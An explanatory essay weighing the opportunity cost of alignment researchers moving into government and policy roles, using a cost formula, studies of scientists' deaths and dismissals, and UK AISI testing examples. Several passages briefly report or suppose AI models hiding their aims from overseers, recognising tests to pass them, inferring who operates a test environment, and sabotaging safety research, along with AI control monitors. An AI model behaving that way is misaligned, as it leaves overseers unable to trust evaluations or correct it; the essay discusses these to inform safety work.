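# The opportunity cost of moving alignment researchers into policy careers

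## The choice and how to count its cost

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably act as intended and checking that they do. Governments that want to regulate or test AI need people who understand these systems closely, and they recruit some of them from alignment research. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. For a researcher who leaves to help shape policy, it is the value of the research they would otherwise have done.

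A researcher on an AI company's alignment team might be offered a two-year post in a government body that tests advanced AI models. If the researcher accepts, the team must find a replacement or do without, while the government body will probably appoint another applicant if the researcher declines. After two years, the researcher may want to return to a field that has changed. Whether the move does good on balance depends on all of this. Governments also pay much less than AI companies, which matters to the researcher, but the calculation leaves out this private cost.

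### The work on each side

What the researcher gives up depends on their research programme, because several programmes share the name "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its users or developers want, and the research includes training language models to follow instructions and invent fewer facts. Social Judiciousness concerns the effects of deployed systems on society, such as bias or the spread of misinformation. Takeover Avoidance concerns future systems that might pursue goals of their own against human interests. Researchers who hold this last ideal use present-day models as stand-ins, for instance by testing whether a model will hide its aims from its overseers. Much day-to-day alignment research is experimental machine learning, in which researchers devise a training method,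 run it, and build tests to catch the model misbehaving.

A policy job is one that mainly produces government decisions, rules, standards or advice. It may include technical research done for those ends, so someone in a policy job can still spend the day writing code. Four kinds of policy job differ in how much of their previous work researchers continue to do after the move.

Among policy careers, technical research inside a government institute preserves the most of an alignment researcher's existing work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches and tests advanced AI, employs people in such roles. In summer 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a listing of vacancies, advertised a post of this type in London, for a workstream lead who would direct technical teams building safeguards and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to inform government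 decisions. An alignment researcher would recognise most of those tasks, and the main change would be in who chooses the research questions.

Alignment researchers who take staff jobs with officials or legislators give up almost all of their research. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the main types of job. In Congress, personal staff handle whatever reaches one member's office, while committee staff specialise and draft more legislation. In the federal agencies, political appointees shape strategy and leave with the administration, while civil servants stay on and carry out policy. According to the guide, the ability to build relationships matters as much as knowledge of the subject, and staff need to be fluent in AI, but at a level well short of the research frontier.

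Think-tank research falls between the two. Analysts outside government publish reports, brief officials and try to make a policy's wording match its purpose. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives an example of a mismatch. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, the rules set a performance threshold, and within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed to fall below it. Think-tank posts are ordinary salaried research jobs. A research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, advertised on the same *Opportunities Board* in 2026, paid $106,680.

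A researcher who advises from outside keeps the research job and gives some time to policy work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for example, lists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto among its senior advisers, while staff of UK AISI and of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

### Replacement and comparative advantage

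The next-best hire is the person who would have taken a post if this researcher had not, and both the government post and the alignment post have one. If the next-best hire for the government post is nearly as good as the researcher, choosing the researcher changes little, however able they are. Little alignment research is lost if the team can hire someone equally good to replace them.

An employer that loses its best candidate sometimes hires nobody. *Building the field of AI safety*, a 2026 career review by Gertler for 80,000 Hours, describes jobs that draw hundreds of applicants but where the best candidate is still significantly better than the second-best. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one special-projects post drew 670 applications, and that some posts stay open for months because employers prefer a vacancy to a bad hire. Eighteen of its 25 interviewees were professionals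 trying to enter the field, who have reason to find its hiring too cautious. Both accounts concern AI safety organisations, and a civil service hires by different rules. Even so, they give reason not to assume that a long list of applicants contains a good substitute.

Comparative advantage means being better suited to one task than another relative to the other people available. It can differ from the task a person does best. Suppose that the researcher and the runner-up could each fill either seat, with these invented outputs:

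| | Research studies in a year | Policy evaluations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6 | 6 |
| Runner-up | 1 | 4 |

The researcher is better at both jobs. If the researcher stays in research and the runner-up goes to government, they produce six studies and four evaluations. If they swap, they produce one study and six evaluations. The swap adds two evaluations but loses five studies, so it is worthwhile only if one evaluation is worth more than two and a half studies. The researcher's comparative advantage is in research, even though the government would get more evaluations by hiring the researcher.

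If everything else stayed the same but the runner-up could complete five studies a year and no evaluations, sending the researcher to government would mean losing one study and gaining six evaluations a year. The sensible choice would probably reverse, even though the researcher had not changed. Advice based only on a person's own talents can't account for this.

### The formula

The considerations so far fit into one expression for the net value of taking the post:

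V = T·q·(p − p0) − T·(r − r0) − L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Net value of taking the post |
| T | Years in the post |
| q | Share of the post's promise that the researcher can expect to realise |
| p | Policy value per year from the researcher |
| p0 | Policy value per year from the next-best hire |
| r | Research value per year from the researcher |
| r0 | The part of r that other people make up |
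| L | Research lost after the post ends |

The first term, the policy gain, counts only what the researcher adds beyond the next-best hire. q reduces it further, because the post may not turn out as hoped. An election may remove the official who wanted the advice, or a budget may disappear, and an 80,000 Hours guide warns of low job security and high turnover in American government work. The value of p can also be negative, because the researcher may do harm by accident. The guide warns that this risk is greater in a government post than in most other AI governance work, since a bad policy is harder to reverse than a misguided report.

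The second term is the research lost during the post. If someone continues alignment research inside a government institute, r should cover only the research they stop doing. L covers the research lost afterwards, whether because the person restarts slowly or never returns. If they never return, L can be much larger than the loss during the two years.

The expression omits any policy work the researcher does after the post, so T should be longer for anyone who expects to stay in government. It also omits effects beyond the first replacement. The move is somewhat better than the formula suggests because the runner-up for the government post will do something else useful, but somewhat worse because whoever fills the seat on the alignment team leaves a job elsewhere.

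A harder problem is that V adds policy value to research value, and the two have no common unit. Research yields methods, findings and trained colleagues, while policy work yields rules, tests and decisions. How to weigh them against each other depends on a view of where the danger lies. Someone who expects AI companies to adopt any safety method that works will value research highly, while someone who expects good methods to go unused until a law requires them will value policy highly. No data set will settle their disagreement before the researcher has to answer the offer. Research value is not a single quantity either. Jha and colleagues point out that work on reducing invented answers is progress by the standard of Task Reliability, but people concerned with Takeover Avoidance may object to it because it makes systems more competent without making them safer.

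Solving for the break-even value gets around part of this. The break-even value is how much a year in policy must add, beyond the next-best hire, to make up for the research lost. Setting V to zero and rearranging gives:

p − p0 = (r − r0 + L/T) / q

The numerator on the right-hand side consists entirely of research by one person in one field, so it can be measured in years of that person's own work. This gives a threshold for the minimum number of years of forgone research that each year in government must be worth. The researcher then has to judge whether this particular post meets the threshold, without comparing all of policy and all of research on one scale. Two people with different views of the danger may still reach different judgements, but their disagreement will be about one number.

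In the rearranged version, halving q doubles the threshold. If other people would make up all the lost research, and the researcher could return at full strength, the threshold falls to zero and any real contribution to policy justifies the move. A short post with a difficult return has a higher threshold, because L is spread over few years. A longer post spreads L over more years, but this lowers the threshold only if L does not grow with the length of the absence.

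### How career advice shifted

People often take advice on this choice, and that advice has moved towards policy. In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours urged a significant number of people to build expertise in the area, but its main suggestion for people with technical skill was technical safety research. It qualified that suggestion in March 2024, conceding in *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* (2024) that its enthusiasm for technical research sometimes left readers thinking this was the main path open to them. That August, in *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its recommended paths and technical safety research down to second.

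80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for the move, including that governments had become readier to act, governance jobs were increasing fast, and industry had begun to push back against rules meant to reduce risk. Even a technical breakthrough would probably need policy behind it before companies applied it consistently. Many people with technical track records were also already choosing governance, which is some evidence for the move because these people were informed. But each one who moves also strengthens the competition for the next policy post, and so raises p0 for whoever comes after. 80,000 Hours added that technical research would still "easily be many people's best option" if they were a good fit for it.

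80,000 Hours ordered its list by expected impact while holding personal fit fixed, and cautioned that the best openings on a lower path will often beat most openings on a higher one. The ranking was never meant to decide a case like the one above. A student choosing between the two paths has little research skill to lose, but a working alignment researcher has more, so personal fit can't be treated as fixed.

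By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had dropped the numbered order. Its *Top career paths* instead marked six paths as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance, which covers policy work that needs technical expertise. Technical safety research and the separate entry for AI policy in the US government were not marked. The site's menu still listed governance and policy first and technical research second among its AI paths, but did not present this order as a ranking.

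The case for technical governance rests on the scarcity of technically trained people in policy. According to 80,000 Hours, they are so rare that a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning is often highly valued in Washington. But if that much training is enough for a given post, the next-best hire may be a recent graduate who would do the job nearly as well as an alignment researcher, and hiring them would take no one away from alignment research.

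### How many people do each kind of work

In 2022 about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety, a field somewhat wider than alignment research, and about 100 on non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy, advocacy and forecasting. By September 2025 there were roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. These estimates, built up organisation by organisation, undercount by leaving out people in universities and companies who do safety research under another name, and overcount by including some institutes where only part of the staff works on the risks of advanced AI. UK AISI's staff are split between the two groups, with about 50 in technical work and 25 in governance. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few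 hundred people.

So technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold. One of the reasons 80,000 Hours gave in 2024 was that governance was the less developed field, and that reason has since weakened, at least by headcount. But fellowships still mostly train researchers. Gertler cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that bring people into AI safety, that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and about 300 people for everything else. An alignment team with a junior vacancy can recruit from the larger group.

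## The research lost when a researcher leaves

When an alignment researcher leaves for a policy job, the team can hire someone else, but the new hire may not restore all the lost research. In the formula for the value of a policy post, r − r0 stands for the research still missing each year. The closest measurements of this loss come from economists who studied what happened in other sciences when a scientist died or was removed in a political purge.

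### What the term contains

The most visible part of r is the researcher's own papers and tools. The tools can matter more than the papers, since other people can reuse a test for hidden aims, or the code that trains a safer model, in experiments its creator never thought of. Researchers also improve their colleagues' output, for instance by spotting a flaw in an experiment before anyone spends a month running it, and they train students and junior staff, whose research may go on for decades.

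Other people can make up some of the lost research. The team may find a replacement, and a rival team already working on the same question may reach the same result. In the invented example below, one unit is a year of the researcher's direct output.

| Part of the calculation | Units per year |
|---|---|
| Own papers and tools | 1.0 |
| Effect on colleagues | 0.3 |
| Effect on students and junior staff | 0.2 |
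| Total (r) | 1.5 |
| Made up by the successor | 0.7 |
| Made up by rival teams | 0.2 |
| Total made up (r0) | 0.9 |
| Research lost (r − r0) | 0.6 |

The estimated loss would be zero if we counted only papers and assumed an equally good successor, and 1.5 if we ignored replacement. The figure of 0.6 also assumes that the successor starts immediately. If the team takes six months to fill the seat and the policy post lasts two years, the successor makes up an average of 0.525 units a year instead of 0.7, and the yearly loss rises to 0.775.

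### Why the average misleads

Suppose a team of ten researchers has produced work worth 100 units over five years. One of them devised a training method that several companies adopted, worth 91 units, and the other nine produced one unit each. If each researcher used the average of 10 units to estimate the loss from their own departure, nine would overstate it tenfold, and the one who devised the training method would understate it about ninefold.

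The average would be a good enough estimate of the loss only if a government hired many researchers at random. Governments instead want people whom ministers and companies will listen to, and these are more likely to be people who have already had a big success. They may not repeat it. If the method worth 91 units owed a lot to luck, the tenth researcher's next five years will probably be worth far less than 91, and one of the other nine may be the greater loss.

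Scientific output is very uneven. According to *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, about 1% of scientists published in every year from 1996 to 2011, and their names appeared on 41.7% of the 25.8 million papers from that period. This share overstates how much depends on each of them, because a paper counts if any of its authors belongs to the group, and a laboratory head who signs all the laboratory's papers would easily qualify. Papers are also a poor measure of value in alignment research, where one widely used test may be worth more than a dozen articles. Still, if alignment research is similarly uneven, a researcher's own record and plans are a better basis for estimating the loss than a field-wide average, which is a starting point at most.

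### What happens to collaborators

To measure how much research is lost when somebody leaves, economists have looked for cases where a team lost a researcher for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. Comparing any team before and after a departure is a bad way to measure the loss. People often leave when a project is going badly or when they have lost interest in it, so the decline may have started before they left.

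In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. On average, each of these stars had written papers with 47 faculty members at medical schools, which gave 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator. The economists matched the collaborators with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthors had survived, then compared the two groups' yearly papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

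The collaborators' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. The fall was smaller but still clear when the economists left out papers written with the star, which naturally stopped. The loss was between 5 and 8%, depending on the measure, and they found no sign of recovery. A 5% fall is hard to notice in one person's work, but across 47 collaborators it adds up to the yearly output of more than two of them, so the effect on colleagues can be a large part of r.

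Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas. Output fell by 12.2% among the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and it fell more for collaborators of heavily cited stars than for those of less cited ones. It fell no more when the star had ties to the funding panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which suggests that the stars had not mainly helped their collaborators to get grants. Collaborators at the star's own institution also lost no more than those elsewhere.

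*Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) supports this reading. Si and Wang also studied unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists, and used what two collaborators had published and cited to measure how close they were intellectually. High-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the scientist who died. By analogy, an alignment researcher's departure would most hurt the few colleagues working on the same problem, some of whom may be at other organisations.

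The fall in collaborators' output took three to four years to become statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that collaborators needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would have felt the absence only when they next applied for a grant, since NIH grants usually run for three to five years. A researcher who spends two years in government might therefore return before their colleagues' output had fallen much. This is less reassuring for alignment research, where company teams do not wait for grants and a line of work can end much sooner.

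### Who moves into the gap

Collaborators are only some of the people who might continue a scientist's work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed whole subfields after a star scientist's death. Their larger sample had 452 stars who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after an illness. They used the wording and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these stars had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose star had lived.

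After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the non-collaborators' extra papers had fully offset the collaborators' decline. The extra papers were good, at least by citations. Non-collaborators' contributions to the most-cited 1% of papers rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the scientists who wrote the extra papers had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on different and more recent literature.

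Two features of the study make r0 lower than this suggests. The count excluded the star's own papers, so the newcomers made up for the collaborators' lost output but not the star's. The newcomers also published no more in total than before. Their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done in other subfields.

Whether newcomers make up for the loss to alignment research depends on where they come from. If a physicist or a product engineer moves into alignment to fill the gap, alignment gains a researcher and another field loses someone. If the newcomer comes from another alignment team, that team now has the gap. The same applies to the successor hired by the departing researcher's own team.

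It is also unclear whether outsiders would have to wait for someone to leave before entering alignment. In the life sciences, many seem to have stayed out of a field because the star was there. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put people off. After a star's death, newcomers' papers rose by about 13% if the star had been among the more heavily cited, and by about 4%, not clearly different from zero, if the star had been less cited. Alignment is a young field and may have fewer such figures, in which case a departure would draw in fewer newcomers.

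Outsiders may also find alignment harder to enter than a biomedical subfield. Some alignment experiments require a company's unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, so even an outsider with a better idea cannot run them without an employer who has both. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with different patterns of collaboration, and note that where equipment is expensive, much depends on who controls access to it. They found effects of similar size in subfields that rely on large clinical trials, which are the closest match to expensive equipment in their data, but these subfields made up only a tenth of the sample and the estimates were imprecise.

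### Students and later recruits

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used this difference in several studies.

The damage to students was severe. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant, and most vacancies stayed open for some time. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other scholars cited its staff. A fall in quality of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between departments) made a student 13 percentage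 points less likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, in a group whose average was about 11.

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) looked at established physicists, chemists and mathematicians in the same buildings who kept their posts, and found that losing local colleagues, even very good ones, had no measurable effect on their productivity. This is consistent with the American results, because Azoulay and colleagues, who studied coauthors, also found that sharing an institution with the star made no difference. A 2009 draft of Waldinger's paper estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The summary of the published version does not include this estimate, so it deserves less weight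 than the other findings.

The American figures are probably the better guide to what an alignment team would lose if a member left. Team members usually share a topic and a code base as well as an office, so they are more like coauthors than like professors on the same corridor in 1930s Germany, who might have worked on quite different things.

The dismissals also affected whom departments could hire afterwards. In Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to Allied bombing reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing stars was much worse than losing other scientists, because stars attract other successful people. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*,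 Waldinger said that once a department loses its stars, "the quality of hires collapses and does not recover". Alignment teams attract recruits partly because of who already works there, so the departure of a well-known member could lower the quality of the next few hires, a loss that the simple example above leaves out. But a dictatorship that expels scholars gives others far more reasons to stay away than one person's move to a government institute does.

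### Why a move should cost less than a death

The studies of death and dismissal probably overstate the loss to colleagues and students when an equally eminent researcher takes a policy job. Researchers who died could give no further help, and the dismissed German professors could do little for their former students because most emigrated at once and those who stayed could no longer use university resources. A researcher who moves into policy can still hand over code, comment on drafts, and take a call when an experiment fails. They may also return to research, though their skills will be less fresh by then.

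Estimates based on the deaths of star scientists overstate the loss further for most alignment researchers, who are not stars. Azoulay and colleagues say they would not expect the deaths of ordinary coauthors to have effects of the same size.

Some differences make the loss larger. An official who tests a company's models may have to keep their distance from former colleagues there, which would rule out much of the informal help they could otherwise give. Someone who sets up a team in government will also naturally think first of the people they used to work with, and if two of them follow, the original team has lost three researchers.

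### The supply of successors

The larger the pool of capable people outside the field, the higher r0 should be. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in IT consultancies, which sell technical work to other companies. They found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees, and used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of them could do technical machine-learning research. Their central estimate was 1,121, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The central estimate is nearly twice the roughly 600 people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025.

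The interval is wide, and the method has known faults. As a check, the team applied it to the AI company Anthropic and got an estimate of nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which they call implausibly low. They attribute the error to assumptions that suit consultancies better than AI companies. About a third of the consultancies appeared to have no research talent.

A work trial in July and August 2025 gave more direct evidence. Eight firms spent three days on a safety task, extending a method for making a language model unlearn chosen knowledge so that it removed the knowledge in stages. Three firms scored above 90% and were recommended for technical safety work, two were recommended conditionally, and three failed. Schons and colleagues had approached 97 companies, 20 applied and eight reached the trial, so these firms were not a random sample. Their rates ranged from $45 to $350 an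 hour, although two did the trial for free. At 2,000 hours a year, one person would cost $90,000 to $700,000.

An alignment team that loses an engineer could probably contract someone to build what it needs. Replacing the person who decides what to build looks harder. Schons and colleagues report that even very competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the results and direct the work. Research fellowships, which were expected to train around 2,000 people in 2026, produce more people who can carry out a project, but few of their graduates will be ready to set a team's agenda. So r0 is high for departing researchers who mostly implement other people's ideas and low for those who supply the ideas.

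### AI as a successor

Schons and colleagues also gave the unlearning task to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted it eight times each, and every attempt failed, with scores between 30 and 40%. Most wrote usable code and a coherent report, but few ran any unlearning to completion. These models date from summer 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what later models can do.

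By autumn 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the work inside AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind said that October it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

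People draw opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some think a researcher's departure matters less, because a successor with AI tools, or the tools alone, can do most of the same work. Others think it matters more, because AI multiplies the effect of a team's good judgment, and each person who leaves takes some of that judgment away.

The disagreement over whether AI will shrink or increase this loss comes down to whether AI will be good at choosing what to study or only at carrying out what someone else has chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher completes one project a year and chooses well enough that 60% of projects prove useful, while the successor's rate is 40%. The team loses 0.2 useful projects a year. If AI runs the experiments and lets each of them direct ten projects a year, the loss grows to two. But if AI also helps choose projects and raises the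 successor's rate to 60%, the loss disappears however many projects they run.

On the evidence above, the second condition is much closer to being met. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but much of the difficulty in alignment research is specifying the task, such as deciding what would count as proof that a model has no hidden aims. The Google DeepMind figure also suggests that people still supply direction, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. It covers all kinds of code and doesn't show whether the person giving direction had to be a scarce researcher or could have been any competent engineer. For now, AI probably means that less research is lost when someone who mainly implements leaves, and more is lost when someone with unusually good judgment about what to try leaves, though this could change within a two-year post.

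AI might also make up the lost research later. If automated researchers could do the same work in 2028, a researcher who leaves in 2026 only delays it by two years. The delay would be harmless for many kinds of research, but it could do harm if the research is on methods of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, because people would need those methods before they could rely on alignment research done by AI.

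### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some alignment research also helps companies build more capable AI sooner, which is a drawback if faster progress is dangerous. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of UK AISI, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that this kind of work in company laboratories "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

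On this view, r is the safety benefit minus the harm done by speeding up AI. If the harm cancels a third of the benefit, and others would continue the same mixture of work, the loss of 0.6 units in the first example falls to 0.4. If the harm from a researcher's work exceeded its safety benefit, r would be negative, and leaving could do good even if the policy job achieved nothing.

Irving does not go that far. He had hoped the safety benefits of his work would outweigh the risk, and he still thinks the arguments for this are right in many cases, although he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. The size of the harm also depends on the research. Work on Task Reliability, such as reducing invented answers, is close to product development, while a test for whether a model hides its aims from its overseers has less obvious commercial use.

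The discount also depends on what the company does after the researcher leaves. It has strong reason to continue the work that improves its products, and less reason to continue the rest. If a successor takes over only the commercially useful half, AI advances as fast as before and only the safety benefit is lost. The researcher would then be wrong to subtract anything for having stopped speeding up AI. Before accepting the policy post, they could ask their manager which of their projects the company would continue without them.

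## What a researcher adds in a policy job

Whether the move is worth the lost research depends on p − p0, the policy value that the researcher adds each year beyond the next-best hire. This difference can be small even in a post with great responsibility. Suppose correcting a technical error in a draft law would be worth 100 units, and an alignment researcher in the post would have a 90% chance of noticing the error and getting it corrected. If the next-best hire is an engineer with an 85% chance, the researcher adds 5 units. If it is a policy specialist with a 20% chance, the researcher adds 70. If the post would otherwise stay empty and nobody would check the draft, the researcher adds 90.

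The 90% depends on the researcher's ability both to notice the error and to persuade someone to correct it. A researcher who notices every error but doesn't know which official controls the draft could do worse than the policy specialist, which would make p − p0 negative.

### Correcting the wording of rules

The simplest way for a researcher to change a policy decision with technical skill is to read a draft and change a definition, a threshold or an exemption. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving recalls that within days of his arrival at UK AISI in 2024, officials asked him to help get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He doesn't say what he changed or who would have checked the text without him, so it is hard to judge how much he added. Most drafting happens in private, and Irving notes that much of the institute's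 influence is behind the scenes.

Many mistakes take little expertise to catch. *Techies Wanted*, an essay that encourages people with technical backgrounds to consider policy work, tells of an influential policymaker who did not know how cheap fine-tuning is. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and it takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. Anyone who can download a model can also use it to strip out the model's safeguards at little cost. On learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restrictions on the open release of some models. If the story is accurate, learning one fact changed an important person's position, but any machine-learning graduate could have supplied that fact, so p and p0 were both high.

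Alignment researchers have a greater advantage when a rule's wording depends on an unsettled research question. For example, a rule might require companies to show that a model will not resist correction by its overseers. An engineer could confirm that the wording made technical sense, but might not consider that a model could pass the test because it recognises it is being tested. A company could then comply with the rule without showing how the model behaves in use.

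### Testing models and judging safety claims

Officials who are worried about a model need someone who can design a test for the danger, get access to the model, and report a result they can act on. The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. UK AISI published its tests on 13 April. According to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, and it succeeded in almost three quarters of attempts at tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Two days later, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis named Mythos in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that new AI models could find and exploit weaknesses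 in software. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also quoted the institute's finding that Mythos was the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber".

It is less clear that the test caused the response. The day before the institute published, Reuters (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator were already holding urgent talks about Mythos with the national cybersecurity agency and major banks. Officials may have seen the results privately by then. But Anthropic's own announcement would probably have alarmed them anyway, in which case the test mainly gave them confidence and detail.

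The Mythos tests also checked a company's claims. A company may call its model dangerous to advertise its power, or safe to help sell it. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that observers disagreed about Mythos but governments wanted independent verification. UK AISI could provide it because its staff had run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models. That record belongs to the institute, so a researcher who joined would benefit from it, but so would the next-best hire.

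None of this obviously needed an alignment researcher. Tests of hacking ability call for security engineers, and a runner-up with that background might well do the job better. Alignment researchers have more to offer when the question is whether a model can be trusted. In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research. The same month its staff reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite their initial countermeasures. If a model can work out who is testing it, it might behave well only during the test. Designing a test that gets round this is alignment research, and few engineers or policy specialists could do it.

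An alignment researcher probably adds the most to tests of trustworthiness, but the clearest case of ministers responding to a test concerned hacking. A researcher who is offered a testing job should find out which kind of test it involves.

Judging safety claims is similar. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that for some risks, such as people tricking a model into helping with biological weapons, developers agree on the details of the threat and have defences in place, so the institute's staff can try to break them. People disagree much more about whether AI systems could escape human control. When the institute began research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do, no developer had defences to inspect, so staff simulated some and attacked those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. An outsider can learn to run a standard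 attack on a safeguard fairly quickly, but needs longer to learn to find the missing step in an argument that a model is under control.

A tester's skill is of little use without access to the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5. If a pre-release test never takes place, hiring the best candidate instead of the runner-up makes no difference to it.

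### Recruiting staff and directing money

A respected researcher can use their reputation, contacts and ability to recognise good research to recruit other technical staff. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving asks experienced research directors who might want his job to get in touch. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, UK AISI had roughly 100 technical experts by March 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many joined because of a particular colleague.

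Judging applicants is harder than advertising a post. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees put most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Unlike engineers from other fields and most policy specialists, a senior alignment researcher can give such endorsements and knows whose to believe.

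When an alignment colleague follows the researcher into government, more alignment research is lost. Recruiting someone from a product team doesn't reduce alignment research, so the researcher's contacts outside alignment may be more useful.

Governments also pay for alignment research, and someone has to choose the projects. In February 2026, the Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its grants can be as large as £1 million and average about £450,000.

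The gain from choosing projects well is unusually easy to compare with the loss of the person's own research, because both are alignment research. If one person's judgement made the £27 million 10% more productive than the next-best hire's would have, the improvement would be worth £2.7 million of extra funding, or six average projects. That is probably more than the person would have completed as a researcher in the same time. A 1% improvement would be worth a little over half a project.

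An engineer or policy specialist would struggle to tell promising proposals from fashionable ones, but could ask outside researchers to review them. The realistic alternative to an alignment researcher is therefore a competent administrator with good reviewers. That administrator might provide most of the same benefit, and the reviewers would keep their research jobs.

### What employers report

Employers have put a price on something close to p − p0. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* covered 25 people at a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Rethink Priorities asked how much money would make them indifferent between hiring their first and second choices in a typical round, and how much would make up for leaving the role empty. The average answers were:

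| | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| A hire instead of an empty role | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, hiring the first-choice candidate instead of the second adds about a third of the value of filling the role at all. A researcher who took credit for everything they achieved in a post would therefore overestimate their contribution about threefold.

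The survey is a rough guide at best. Answers to each question typically ranged over two to three orders of magnitude, so a few very high ones could raise the average, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. Respondents were describing their own organisations, mostly charities, rather than government departments. Rethink Priorities did not separate technical hires from governance hires. In another question, respondents rated leadership, management and government expertise as more valuable to recruit over the next five years than many technical skills. But they were rating the needs of the whole movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare.

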